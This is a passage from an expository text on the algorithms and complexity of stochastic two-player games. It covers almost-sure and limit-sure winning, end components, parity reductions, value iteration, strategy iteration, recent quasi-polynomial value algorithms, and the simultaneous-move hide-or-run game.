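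For reachability, this proves the earlier claim that almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide in turn-based games, because outside the almost-sure region the value is below 1 by a fixed margin.

Each round takes $O(m)$ time and every round but the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm takes $O(nm)$ time. The number of rounds can grow in proportion to $n$. Suppose chance state $D_1$ leads to Goal or Trap, $D_2$ to Goal or $D_1$, $D_3$ to Goal or $D_2$, and so on. The algorithm removes Trap first and then only one of these states per round. A common refinement also removes, in the same round, every state from which player 2 can force a positive chance of entering the states just removed. This removes the whole chain in one round, but the worst-case bound is still $O(nm)$.

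For comparison, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the value of turn-based reachability games, and *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* describes whether one exists as a major long-standing open problem. Value iteration, the standard numerical method, needs the exact probabilities to repeatedly update its estimates of the value.

The almost-sure strategy takes at most $n/p^n$ steps on average, and the actual average can be close to this bound. Getting ten heads in a row takes 2,046 tosses on average with a fair coin, and about $10^{20}$ with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01.

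### Safety, with chance as an adversary

Player 1 has a probability-one strategy for safety exactly when player 2 cannot force a positive chance of entering a bad state. The positive-reachability algorithm, with the players' roles swapped, finds the states from which player 2 can force this. It starts with the set of bad states. It then repeatedly adds any state of player 2 or of chance that has at least one successor in the set, and any state of player 1 whose successors are all in the set, until no more can be added. Let $L$ be the final set.

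Outside $L$, every player 1 state has an edge that stays outside, and no player 2 or chance state has an edge into $L$. Player 1 can therefore stay safe for certain. From a state in $L$, player 2 can make the play reach a bad state within $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$, so no player 1 strategy is safe with probability above $1-p^n$. This confirms that the sure, almost-sure and limit-sure regions for safety are the same in turn-based games.

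The equality also holds for individual strategies. Any strategy that is safe with probability 1 is surely safe, whatever the random outcomes. Suppose a strategy $\sigma$ is not surely safe. Then some play consistent with $\sigma$ enters a bad state after some finite number $k$ of steps. If player 2 makes the same moves as in that play, the probability of those $k$ steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so $\sigma$ fails with positive probability.

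The argument fails for reachability because a play, such as the endless run of tails, misses the target only if it avoids it at every one of infinitely many steps.

For safety, then, an algorithm can treat chance as if player 2 controlled it. If Trap is the bad state in the example, $L$ starts with Trap and adds Gamble and Strike, then C, then B, then D. From A, player 1 can avoid Trap for certain by always tossing, though this strategy reaches Goal only almost surely. The computation takes $O(m)$ time, and a shield can then use the safe region to decide which of a learning agent's moves to block.

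This reasoning requires every possible outcome to have positive probability. If chance picks a real number uniformly between 0 and 1 and only the number 1/2 is bad, the player is safe with probability 1 but not for certain. This cannot happen in a finite game.

Positive safety, where player 1 only wants some chance of avoiding the bad states forever, is harder to compute than almost-sure safety. The algorithm must use the nested search to find the states from which player 2 can reach a bad state almost surely, then return all the others.

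### End components and Büchi objectives

With a single player, the long-run behaviour of the game depends on its end components. An end component of an MDP is a set of states, together with at least one move at each, such that none of the chosen moves can lead out of the set and the player can get from any state in the set to any other using only these moves.

Inside an end component, the player can visit every state infinitely often with probability 1 by choosing among these moves uniformly at random. This works because the chance of reaching any given state within $n$ steps is at least some fixed positive number from anywhere in the component, and the player gets infinitely many attempts.

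Under any strategy, the states that play visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If play uses a move infinitely often, then with probability 1 each possible outcome of that move also occurs infinitely often. Such a move therefore cannot lead out of the set of states visited infinitely often.

Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger. It can go from Charger to Hall. In Hall it can try to return, which gets it to Charger with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in Hall, or it can go to Basement, where it stays. Charger and Hall form an end component with the moves between them, and Basement forms another on its own. The robot can satisfy the Büchi objective almost surely from Charger or Hall, but its probability of doing so from Basement is zero.

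A player can almost surely satisfy a Büchi objective if and only if the player can almost surely reach an end component that contains a target state. The union of two end components that share a state is also an end component, so the algorithm needs only the maximal ones. To find them, it splits the graph into strongly connected components, which are the maximal sets of states that can all reach one another. It deletes every move that might leave its component, every state with no moves left, and every move that might lead to a deleted state. It then splits what remains and repeats until nothing changes. This takes at most about $n$ passes over the graph, or $O(nm)$ time. Finally, it runs the almost-sure reachability algorithm with the maximal end components that contain a target state as the target.

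Parity objectives in an MDP take only a little more work, and the running time is still polynomial. An end component is good if its smallest priority is even. For each even priority $k$, the algorithm deletes all states with priorities below $k$, finds the maximal end components of the rest and keeps those that contain a state of priority $k$. It then looks for a strategy that almost surely reaches one of the components it kept.

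End components are no longer enough when there is an opponent, because player 2 may be able to force play out of them or keep it away from the target. The nested fixed point still works for Büchi objectives if we change it so that a target state starts in $Y$ only when player 1 can ensure that the next state is in $X$. From every state in the final $X$, play then has a fixed positive chance of visiting a target within $n$ steps without leaving $X$, so it visits targets infinitely often with probability 1. The running time remains $O(nm)$.

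### Replacing chance in parity games

Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger's *Simple Stochastic Parity Games* (2003) shows how to remove chance from two-player stochastic games with parity objectives by replacing each chance state with a small group of states at which the players choose. Player 1 can win the new game from an original state exactly when player 1 can win the stochastic game from that state with probability one.

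Büchi objectives, with priority 0 at the targets and 1 elsewhere, show how this works. At a chance state with priority 1, player 2 has two options:

- She picks the successor herself, but play first passes through an extra state with priority 0.
- She lets player 1 pick the successor, and play first passes through an extra state with priority 1.

At a chance state that is itself a target, she simply picks the successor.

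Player 2 can thus decide the outcome of chance events any finite number of times, which corresponds to any finite run of bad luck having positive probability. If she never stops, priority 0 occurs infinitely often and she loses, just as an endless run of bad luck has probability 0 in the coin example.

To see that the new game gives the right answer, suppose first that player 1 wins the stochastic game almost surely from some state. The nested fixed point gives the order in which states joined $Y$. In the new game, player 1 always picks a state that joined earlier, both on her own moves and when player 2 lets her pick for chance. If player 2 picks for chance only finitely often, then from some point on every step brings play closer to the target, and play reaches it again and again. If player 2 picks for chance infinitely often, priority 0 occurs infinitely often. Player 1 wins in both cases.

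Now suppose player 1 wins the new game. Parity games without chance always have positional winning strategies, so player 1 can use one and make the same moves in the stochastic game. If this did not win almost surely, player 2 would have a positional strategy under which play could enter a set of states that contains no target and that play can never leave. In the new game, she could pick the chance outcomes that lead into this set and then let player 1 pick all later ones. Player 1 could not escape, because no chance outcome leads out of the set. Only priority 1 would occur from then on, so player 1 would lose the new game, which contradicts the assumption.

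The general construction is similar. At a chance state with priority $k$, player 2 names an even number $2j$ between 0 and $k+1$. Player 1 then chooses who picks the successor, except that player 2 has to pick when $j=0$. If player 2 picks, play passes through an extra state with priority $2j$, and if player 1 picks, it passes through one with priority $2j-1$. The extra state's priority therefore favours the player who did not pick. The construction turns a game with $n$ states and $d$ priorities into one with $O(nd)$ states.

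The running time then depends on how fast an algorithm can solve parity games without chance. Positional winning strategies put this problem in both NP and co-NP, because after one player's strategy is fixed a computer can check in polynomial time whether it wins. For decades the best algorithms nevertheless took far longer than polynomial time, about $n^{O(\sqrt n)}$ in the worst case. In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues, in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, reduced this to

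$$O\bigl(n^{\lceil \log_2 d\rceil+6}\bigr).$$

Doubling the number of priorities adds 1 to the exponent. The bound is $O(n^5)$ when there are fewer than $\log_2 n$ priorities. Many applications have far fewer priorities than states.

The algorithm keeps a short summary of the play so far. If the winner uses a positional winning strategy, this summary identifies the winner after finitely many steps. The infinite game then becomes a reachability game on pairs of states and summaries, which backward growth can solve. There are only quasi-polynomially many summaries, so the enlarged game is still manageable in theory. Calude and colleagues report that, in practice, an older recursive algorithm by Wiesław Zielonka was the most useful in a comparison of solvers. The blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2024) calls the 2017 result surprising and mentions that it can also be used outside games to check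 whether a system meets a specification in the μ-calculus, a logic for describing behaviour over time.

Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm. In the preprint *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025), van der Heijden announces an $O(n^2(n+m))$-time algorithm that repeatedly removes regions whose winner it has determined. But almost a year later, Soleymani and Farina still cite quasi-polynomial algorithms as the known result for parity games. Their method also gives a quasi-polynomial bound for computing the values of turn-based stochastic parity games, so the gap between the known bounds for the qualitative and quantitative questions is smaller for parity than for reachability.

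### What the answer depends on

None of these algorithms uses a transition probability except to check whether it is zero. Two finite turn-based games with the same states, moves and supports therefore have the same almost-sure winning regions and positional winning strategies for every parity objective. Once both players fix positional strategies, play reaches with probability 1 a set of states that it cannot leave, and then visits each of them infinitely often. The graph alone determines which such sets play can reach.

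The game has to be finite for the graph alone to determine whether a player can win with probability 1. Consider a walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … that starts at 1 and at each step goes down by one with probability $q$ and otherwise up by one. If $q$ is at least 1/2, the walk reaches 0 with probability 1. If $q$ is 0.49, the probability is only about 0.96, although the graph is the same.

Whether the graph alone is enough also depends on the objective. Suppose a game pays 1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise at every step. Its long-run average is $2q-1$ with probability 1, so the objective "the long-run average is positive" holds with probability 1 when $q = 0.51$ and probability 0 when $q = 0.49$, although the graph is the same. Parity objectives don't have this problem because they depend only on which states recur, not on how often.

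The table shows how small changes to a game affect the almost-sure answer and the value. The last two rows involve a state called Wait, whose only move always leads back to Wait before the change. In the third row, the probability of moving to Trap is taken from the probability of staying at A.

| Change | Almost-sure winning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss at A reaches Goal with probability 0.01 instead of 0.5 | Yes, before and after | 1, before and after |
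| Gamble at B reaches Goal with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9 | No, before and after | From 0.9 to 0.5 |
| Toss at A gains a $10^{-9}$ chance of Trap | From yes to no | From 1 to about $1-2\times10^{-9}$ |
| Wait gains a $10^{-9}$ chance of a bad state (safety) | From yes to no | From 1 to 0 |
| Wait gains a $10^{-9}$ chance of Goal (reachability) | From no to yes | From 0 to 1 |

The first two changes don't alter the support, so the almost-sure answer stays the same. The value may change, but only continuously. For each pair of positional strategies, the probability of winning is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the denominator is nonzero while the support and strategies are fixed. The value is a max-min of these probabilities over finitely many strategy pairs, so it is also continuous.

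The other three changes add a transition and reverse the almost-sure answer. In the third row, the reversal greatly overstates the practical difference, since player 1's chance of winning falls by only two in a billion. In the fourth row, the value changes as drastically as the answer, because the system is now certain to fail eventually, like the machine that runs fast. If Wait had a second move without the new transition, player 1 could choose it and keep the guarantee.

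The third and fourth rows differ because of how often play takes the risk. The probability of ever taking a transition of probability $10^{-9}$ is at most $10^{-9}$ times the expected number of opportunities. Tossing a fair coin at A takes two tosses on average, so the bound there is $2\times10^{-9}$. At Wait the number of opportunities is infinite, so the bound is useless. The robot also has to return to its charger infinitely often. If each attempt to return had a $10^{-9}$ chance of sending it to Basement, Charger and Hall would no longer form an end component, and the highest probability of visiting the charger infinitely often would drop from 1 to 0.

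Over a limited time, however, even the change at Wait has little effect. If each step takes a second, the system stays safe for a whole day with probability about 0.9999, and fails after 32 years on average. With a reward of 1 for each safe step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted payoff falls from 100 by only about 0.00001.

Probabilities that don't affect whether player 1 can win with probability one can still determine how much a new risk lowers the chance of winning. If Toss reaches Goal with probability $g$ and Trap with probability $t$, and otherwise returns to A, then tossing until the game ends wins with probability $g/(g+t)$. When $t=0$, this is 1 for every positive $g$. When $t=10^{-9}$, the chance of losing is about $2\times10^{-9}$ if $g=0.5$ and about $10^{-7}$ if $g=0.01$. If $g$ is also $10^{-9}$, tossing wins only half the time, and player 1 does better by passing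 to B and gambling.

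## Computing optimal values, and how much harder it is

To compute the value of a state, an algorithm needs the transition probabilities as well as the graph. In an MDP, this takes polynomial time. When there is an opponent, the best algorithms for decades took subexponential time, such as $2^{\sqrt n}$, and in October 2026 the bound fell to quasi-polynomial.

### The value equations

For a reachability objective, the value $v(s)$ is 1 at the target and 0 at any state with no path to the target. At every other state it satisfies

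$$v(s)=\begin{cases}\max_{s'} v(s') & \text{if player 1 moves at } s,\\ \min_{s'} v(s') & \text{if player 2 moves at } s,\\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,v(s') & \text{if } s \text{ is a chance state,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the successors of $s$ and $P(s,s')$ is the transition probability.

The following game has two such states besides Goal and Trap. To keep the equations short, we leave out the chance states and define the value of a move as the average value of its outcomes.

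| State | Who moves | Available moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | Player 1 | *Rush*: Goal or Trap with probability 0.5 each. *Probe*: Goal with probability 0.4, otherwise F |
| F | Player 2 | *Delay*: E or Trap with probability 0.5 each. *Attack*: Goal with probability 0.4, otherwise Trap |

Writing $e$ and $f$ for the two values, we get

$$e=\max(0.5,\ 0.4+0.6f),\qquad f=\min(0.5e,\ 0.4).$$

Suppose player 1 probes and player 2 delays. Then $e = 0.4 + 0.3e$, so $e = 4/7$, or about 0.571, and $f = 2/7$, or about 0.286. Player 1 would get only 0.5 by rushing. If player 2 attacked at F, player 1 would get 0.4 there instead of 0.286. Neither player gains by switching, so these are the values.

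If rushing succeeded with probability 0.6, player 1 would rush, and the values would be 0.6 and 0.3. The graph and all the qualitative answers would stay the same, but the optimal strategy would change. Here we could find the optimal strategy by trying all four combinations of moves, but with two moves at each of 100 states there would be $2^{100}$ combinations, too many to try.

### Linear programming for one player

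Linear programming finds the minimum or maximum of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. If only player 1 has choices, the value is the solution of the program that minimises $\sum_s v(s)$ subject to $v \ge 0$, $v = 1$ at the target, and

$$v(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and move } a.$$

The inequalities keep $v(s)$ at least as high as the value of every move, and the minimisation removes any excess. If player 2 always delays in the example, the constraints are $e\ge 0.5$, $e \ge 0.4+0.6f$ and $f\ge 0.5e$, and minimising $e+f$ again gives $e=4/7$ and $f=2/7$.

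If only player 2 has choices, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the sum. A backward search must first find the states where she can avoid the target for certain, and $v$ is set to 0 there. Otherwise a state where she can wait forever would only have to satisfy $v \le v$, and maximising the sum could raise its value to 1.

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the classical polynomial-time algorithms take more arithmetic steps as the number of digits in the probabilities grows. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The programs above are ordinary linear programs, so such a bound also holds for computing the values of an MDP with this algorithm.

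With two players, some inequalities bound variables from below and others from above, so neither minimising nor maximising all the variables works. In the example the constraints are $e\ge 0.5$, $e\ge 0.4+0.6f$, $f\le 0.5e$ and $f\le 0.4$. Minimising $e$ gives 0.5, which is too low, and maximising $f$ gives 0.4, which is too high. Minimising $e-f$ gives the right answer. If play is sure to end whatever the players do, minimising some weighted sum of the variables always gives the right answer, but nobody knows how to find the weights in polynomial time.

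### Value iteration and when to stop it

Value iteration starts with an estimate of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. It then repeatedly computes new estimates by putting the current ones into the right-hand sides of the equations. After $k$ updates, the estimate at a state is the highest probability player 1 can guarantee of reaching the target from there within $k$ steps. The estimates therefore never decrease, and they approach the value from below.

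The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Suppose a state has only one move, which leads to Goal with probability $10^{-9}$, to Trap with probability $10^{-9}$, and otherwise back to the same state. Its value is 1/2. The first update raises the estimate from 0 to $10^{-9}$. A program that stops when no estimate has changed by more than $10^{-6}$ will stop after this update and return $10^{-9}$.

A second sequence of estimates can detect this error. It starts at 0 in states known to have value 0, such as Trap, and at 1 in all others. It uses the same updates, so it never falls below the value. The program stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the game with E and F, the two sequences develop as follows.

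| Updates | Bounds on E | Bounds on F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.592 | 0.275 to 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.565 to 0.592 | 0.275 to 0.296 |

But the upper estimates don't always come down. Give player 1 an extra move at E, *Wait*, that stays at E. The true values do not change, because waiting achieves nothing, but the equation for E becomes

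$$e=\max(e,\ 0.5,\ 0.4+0.6f).$$

Now every $e$ from 4/7 to 1 solves the equations, with $f = \min(0.5e, 0.4)$. The upper estimate for E starts at 1 and stays there. The lower estimates still approach 4/7, because the value is always the smallest solution. They start below every solution, and an update never raises them above a solution.

The cause is an end component that contains no target, such as E on its own with the move *Wait*. The equations allow high estimates for the states in such a component because those estimates can be based on one another, even though a player who stays there forever never wins.

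In an MDP, the repair is to merge each end component without a target into a single state and keep only the moves that might leave the component. If no such moves exist, the merged state has value 0. Merging is safe because the player can get from any state of the component to any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same value. The equations for the merged MDP have only one solution, and both sequences of estimates converge to it.

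Merging doesn't work with two players, because the states in a cycle may have different values. In the five-state game, play can go back and forth between B and C, but B is worth 0.9 and C only 0.2, since player 2 can strike at C. An algorithm can lower the upper estimates instead. If player 2 can keep play inside a component until player 1 chooses to leave, no state in it is worth more to player 1 than their best exit. From B and C that exit is the gamble, so 0.9 is an upper bound for both. The algorithm must repeat this for suitably chosen components as the estimates change.

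Bounds from both sides make the answer reliable, but computing it can still be slow. In the example with value 1/2, the gap after $k$ updates is $(1-2\times 10^{-9})^k$, so it takes about 2.3 billion updates to bring it below 0.01. The same kind of delay can occur without very small probabilities in the input. About thirty states and a fair coin are enough if player 1 needs thirty heads in a row before a final toss decides between Goal and Trap.

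*Algorithms for Linear Equations* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) refines the analysis of value iteration for reachability using the spectral gap, which measures how quickly such a process settles. Every two updates, the error falls by 70% in the game with E and F, but by only two parts in a billion in the example with the billion-to-one chances.

### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration improves a positional strategy for player 1 instead of a list of estimates. Fixing this strategy leaves an MDP for player 2, whose values the algorithm computes by linear programming. It then looks for states where another move would give player 1 a strictly higher value, switches to those moves and repeats the process with the new strategy.

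In the game with E and F, suppose player 1 starts by rushing. Then E is worth 0.5, and player 2 delays at F, so F is worth 0.25. Probing would give player 1 $0.4 + 0.6\times 0.25 = 0.55$, so player 1 switches. Player 2's best reply is still to delay, and the values of E and F become 4/7 and 2/7. Rushing is worse than probing at these values, so the method stops after two rounds with the exact answer.

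Each round raises at least one value and lowers none, so no strategy comes up twice and the method stops. The answer is correct even if the game has end components. When no switch helps, the values of the current strategy solve the equations. These values are at most the true values, because no strategy guarantees more than the true value, and at least the true values, because the true values are the smallest solution.

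The number of rounds is often small in practice, but the worst case depends on the rule for choosing switches. Dantzig's rule, borrowed from linear programming, makes only the switch with the largest immediate gain. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that its number of steps has no polynomial bound in the size of the graph alone, even in games without chance. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (2026) gives an exponential lower bound for this rule and a variant of the simplex method in discounted games without chance.

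Better bounds are known for restricted inputs. With a fixed discount factor, strategy iteration is strongly polynomial, and Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues improve the best bound by a logarithmic factor. Hard games also seem to become easier when their numbers change slightly. In a smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the game, small random noise is added to its numbers, and the bound applies to the resulting game. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026), and Loff and Skomra, in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026), independently proved polynomial smoothed bounds for games without chance on any graph.

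### Short proofs without a fast algorithm

Complexity theorists usually study the yes-or-no question of whether the value of a given state is at least 1/2. Condon showed that this question is in both NP and co-NP, which follows from both players having optimal positional strategies.

If the answer is yes, an optimal positional strategy for player 1 is a proof. A verifier fixes the strategy, solves the remaining MDP for player 2 by linear programming, and compares the result with 1/2. At E, probing proves a yes answer because player 2's best reply leaves player 1 with 4/7. If the answer is no, an optimal strategy for player 2 is a proof in the same way. At F, delaying proves a no answer because it holds player 1 to 2/7.

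So the problem can't be NP-complete unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Linear programming and primality testing were also known to have short proofs for both yes and no answers before anyone found polynomial-time algorithms for them. For stochastic games, Walter Ludwig found a randomised subexponential algorithm in 1995. In July 2026, Zwick (2026) was still improving bounds of this type in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*.

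Questions about other thresholds can be reduced to questions about 1/2. To test whether a state has a value of at least 0.8, we can add an initial chance state that leads to it with probability 5/8 and to Trap otherwise. The new state has a value of at least 1/2 exactly when the old one has a value of at least 0.8. With a fair coin instead, the new state has a value of at least 1/2 exactly when the old one has a value of 1.

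An initial coin toss does not give a reduction in the other direction. If the toss can lead to Trap, the new value is always below 1. If it leads to either Goal or the old state, the new value is 1 only when the old value is 1. This is consistent with the difference in difficulty, since value 1 in turn-based reachability games is the same as almost-sure winning, which the nested graph search decides in polynomial time.

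### One problem in several forms

Values are also hard to compute for objectives other than reachability. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved in 2009 that several kinds of turn-based stochastic game, including simple stochastic, parity, discounted and mean-payoff games, are equivalent up to polynomial factors. A solver for any one of these can be used to solve the others with polynomially many calls.

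Reachability is a special case of parity. In parity games without chance, rewards can replace priorities. With $n$ states and priorities up to $d$, give each state with priority $k$ the reward $n^{d-k}$ if $k$ is even and $-n^{d-k}$ if $k$ is odd. When both players use positional strategies, play ends in a cycle of at most $n$ states. The reward for the smallest priority in the cycle outweighs all the rewards for larger priorities combined, so the average reward is positive exactly when the smallest priority is even. The reduction is harder in games with chance, because play may visit a state with a small priority very rarely.

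A mean-payoff game can be solved as a discounted game with a discount factor $\lambda$ close enough to 1, because $(1-\lambda)$ times the discounted value approaches the long-run average as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If the game has no chance and the rewards are whole numbers, the possible averages are fractions with denominators of at most $n$, so two different averages are at least $1/n^2$ apart. A good enough approximation therefore identifies the exact value. With chance, the denominators can be exponentially large, so $1-\lambda$ may have to be exponentially small, but writing down such a $\lambda$ still takes only polynomially many digits.

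Finally, the random-stopping construction described earlier turns a discounted game into a reachability game, which completes the cycle of reductions. The resulting game may continue for exponentially many steps, because its chance of stopping at each step is only $1-\lambda$, and value iteration is too slow for such games.

Knowing the values does not always make optimal strategies easy to find. In a discounted game, any move that attains the maximum in the value equation is optimal, but in a reachability game such a move may not be. At E with the extra move, for example, *Wait* and *Probe* both attain the maximum, but a player who always waits never wins. A backward search among the moves that preserve the value finds an optimal strategy.

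Dorfman and Zwick (2026) show in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that, for mean-payoff games without chance, finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. This holds even given an optimal strategy for the other player. The best reply to that strategy is easy to compute, but it may not be optimal, since it may do badly against other strategies.

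### The quasi-polynomial algorithms of October 2026

Neither the 2017 quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games without chance nor the methods that followed it led to a quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games. Zwick and Paterson (1996) gave an algorithm for mean-payoff games whose running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the rewards but exponential in their number of digits.

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm uses the value equations differently. For a game that stops with probability at least $\gamma$ at each step, let $f$ be the function that performs one update of value iteration on all $d$ states at once. If two lists of estimates differ by at most $\delta$ at every state, their updates differ by at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$. This makes $f$ a contraction in the maximum norm, so it has exactly one fixed point, a list of estimates that the update leaves unchanged. This fixed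 point is the list of values.

Value iteration applies $f$ again and again, which takes about $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac1\varepsilon$ updates to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. For the games that come out of the reductions, $1/\gamma$ can be exponential. Soleymani and Farina find a point within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point with at most

$$\left(\log\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

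arithmetic operations and evaluations of $f$, for some constant $C$. The bound depends on the logarithm of $1/\gamma$ and not on $1/\gamma$ itself. If $\gamma$ is $10^{-9}$, for example, $1/\gamma$ is a billion but its natural logarithm is only about 21.

The algorithm keeps a cube with sides of length $D$ that contains the fixed point. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every coordinate inward by $D/8$. The sides shrink to $7D/8$, so about 156 rounds reduce them from 1 to $10^{-9}$. In each coordinate, at least one face can always be moved without excluding the fixed point, but it is hard to identify that face when the fixed point lies close to the other one.

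To find out, the algorithm uses recursion and voting:

- It works with boxes whose sides may have different lengths and splits the coordinates into narrow and wide ones at the median length. It fixes the wide coordinates at the centre of the box and solves for the narrow ones, then does the reverse. Each of these problems has at most half as many coordinates.
- It combines the two answers into a candidate point $x$ and computes $f(x)$. If $x$ and $f(x)$ nearly agree, $x$ is close enough to the fixed point and the search is over. If not, $f(x)$ shows correctly which faces are nearest to the fixed point and which are farthest from it, but only for faces within a tiny margin of the extremes.
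- It widens this margin to $D/8$ by shifting the faces slightly, repeating the test and taking a weighted vote. This is a version of boosting, a technique from machine learning that combines many weak predictions into an accurate one.

Repeating the test with small shifts would also widen the margin, but the number of tests would grow in proportion to $1/\gamma$ or faster. Boosting reduces this number to a power of the logarithm, with an exponent proportional to $\log d$. Halving the coordinates gives about $\log d$ levels of recursion, each contributing a factor of this size, so the final exponent contains $\log^2 d$.

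The values of a simple stochastic game are fractions with denominators of bounded size, so a sufficiently accurate approximation determines them exactly. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm also solves turn-based stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games in quasi-polynomial time, because Andersson and Miltersen showed that solving these games is computationally equivalent to solving simple stochastic games. The algorithm approximates the values of discounted games with simultaneous moves as well.

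OpenAI obtained similar results separately. On October 6, 2026, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *Open No More*. An unreleased OpenAI model produced them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science results, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising the estimate at one state never lowers an update at another, while their own method works for any contraction in the maximum norm, including functions that don't come from a game.

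For turn-based games with chance and two players, the known bounds are now:

| Objective | Winning with probability one | Value at least 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | $O(m)$ | Quasi-polynomial |
| Reachability | $O(nm)$ | Quasi-polynomial |
| Büchi | $O(nm)$ | Quasi-polynomial |
| Parity | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial |

A gap therefore remains for every objective except parity. The bounds are only upper bounds, and nobody has shown that computing values takes longer than polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for reachability values would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the right-hand column and for the almost-sure question for parity.

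No such algorithm had appeared by November 2026, when *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* described its existence as open. One possible route is semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024), in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, show that a polynomial-time test for whether a semidefinite program has a solution would make it possible to solve simple stochastic, mean-payoff and parity games in polynomial time.

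The new algorithms matter more to theory than to practice. When $\log\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}$ is polynomial in $d$, the bound is $\exp(O(\log^3 d))$. For 1,000 states, $\exp(\ln^3 d)$ is about $10^{143}$, ignoring the constant in the exponent. Value iteration and strategy iteration have worse guarantees but are far more usable on typical games.

### Probability one with a payoff threshold

The table does not imply that every question asking for probability one is easy. The following game involves no chance, and its objective is that the long-run average reward is at least some threshold $t$.

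| State | Who moves | Available moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Player 1 | *Stay*: reward 1, remain at X. *Cross*: reward 6, go to Y |
| Y | Player 2 | *Stay*: reward 1.5, remain at Y. *Return*: reward −2, go to X |

If player 1 always stays at X, the average is 1. If player 1 always crosses, player 2 can return every time, for an average of $(6-2)/2 = 2$, or stay at Y, for an average of 1.5. Player 2 stays, so the value is 1.5. Player 1 can therefore ensure an average of at least $t$ with probability 1 when $t = 1.5$ but not when $t = 1.6$. Deciding this requires comparing averages over cycles, so a search that ignores the sizes of the rewards cannot do it.

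The same holds for every mean-payoff game without chance. Both players have optimal positional strategies, and when both use them, the outcome is certain. "Player 1 can ensure an average of at least $t$ with probability 1" then means the same as "the value is at least $t$", so an algorithm for the almost-sure question with thresholds solves all mean-payoff games. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2013) conclude in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* that a polynomial-time method for finding the almost-sure winning region, or even the positive one, in games with simultaneous moves would settle the complexity of mean-payoff games.

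In turn-based games with chance, the almost-sure question is also no harder than computing expected averages. An algorithm can compute the highest expected average player 1 can guarantee from each state and remove the states where it is below $t$. It also removes every state from which player 2 can force a positive chance of reaching a removed state. It then repeats this on the smaller game until there are no more states to remove, which takes at most $n$ rounds.

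From a removed state, player 2 can always make the average fall below $t$ with positive probability. In the remaining game, player 1 has an optimal positional strategy that guarantees an expected average of at least $t$ from every state. The average is therefore at least $t$ in every set of states where play can settle, because otherwise the guarantee would fail for play starting in that set. So player 1 meets the threshold with probability 1. This procedure runs in quasi-polynomial time when it uses the October 2026 algorithms as its solver.

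Two special cases remain polynomial. In an MDP, the algorithm can find the maximal end components, compute the best average in each by linear programming, and check whether the player can almost surely reach those where it is at least $t$. With two players, the problem is polynomial when $t$ is the highest reward in the game. If the players use positional strategies, play settles in a set of states that it visits over and over, and the average there equals the highest reward only if every reward there does. This condition is a parity objective with two priorities. For any lower threshold, high rewards can make up for occasional low ones, so the algorithm has to add them up.

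## Simultaneous moves: games with value one that no strategy wins with probability one

When both players move at once, player 1 may be able to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 but have no strategy that wins with probability 1. The standard example is the hide-or-run game, which de Alfaro and colleagues adapted from a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau.

### The hide-or-run game

A runner (player 1) is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. A thrower (player 2) has one snowball. In each round, the runner chooses to hide or run and, at the same time, the thrower chooses to throw or wait.

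| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runner hides | Home, since the snowball is gone | Another round |
| Runner runs | Wet | Home |

Home and Wet are final. The rules involve no chance.

Suppose the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. If the thrower throws in round $k$, the runner is still behind the hill with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}$ and gets hit with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{k-1}$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. If she never throws, the runner gets home with probability 1. The runner therefore wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the thrower does, and the value of the game is 1.

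But no strategy of the runner wins with probability 1. If the runner never runs while the thrower waits, a thrower who always waits keeps the runner from reaching Home. Otherwise, if the thrower keeps waiting, there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability. A thrower who waits until that round and then throws hits the runner with that probability.

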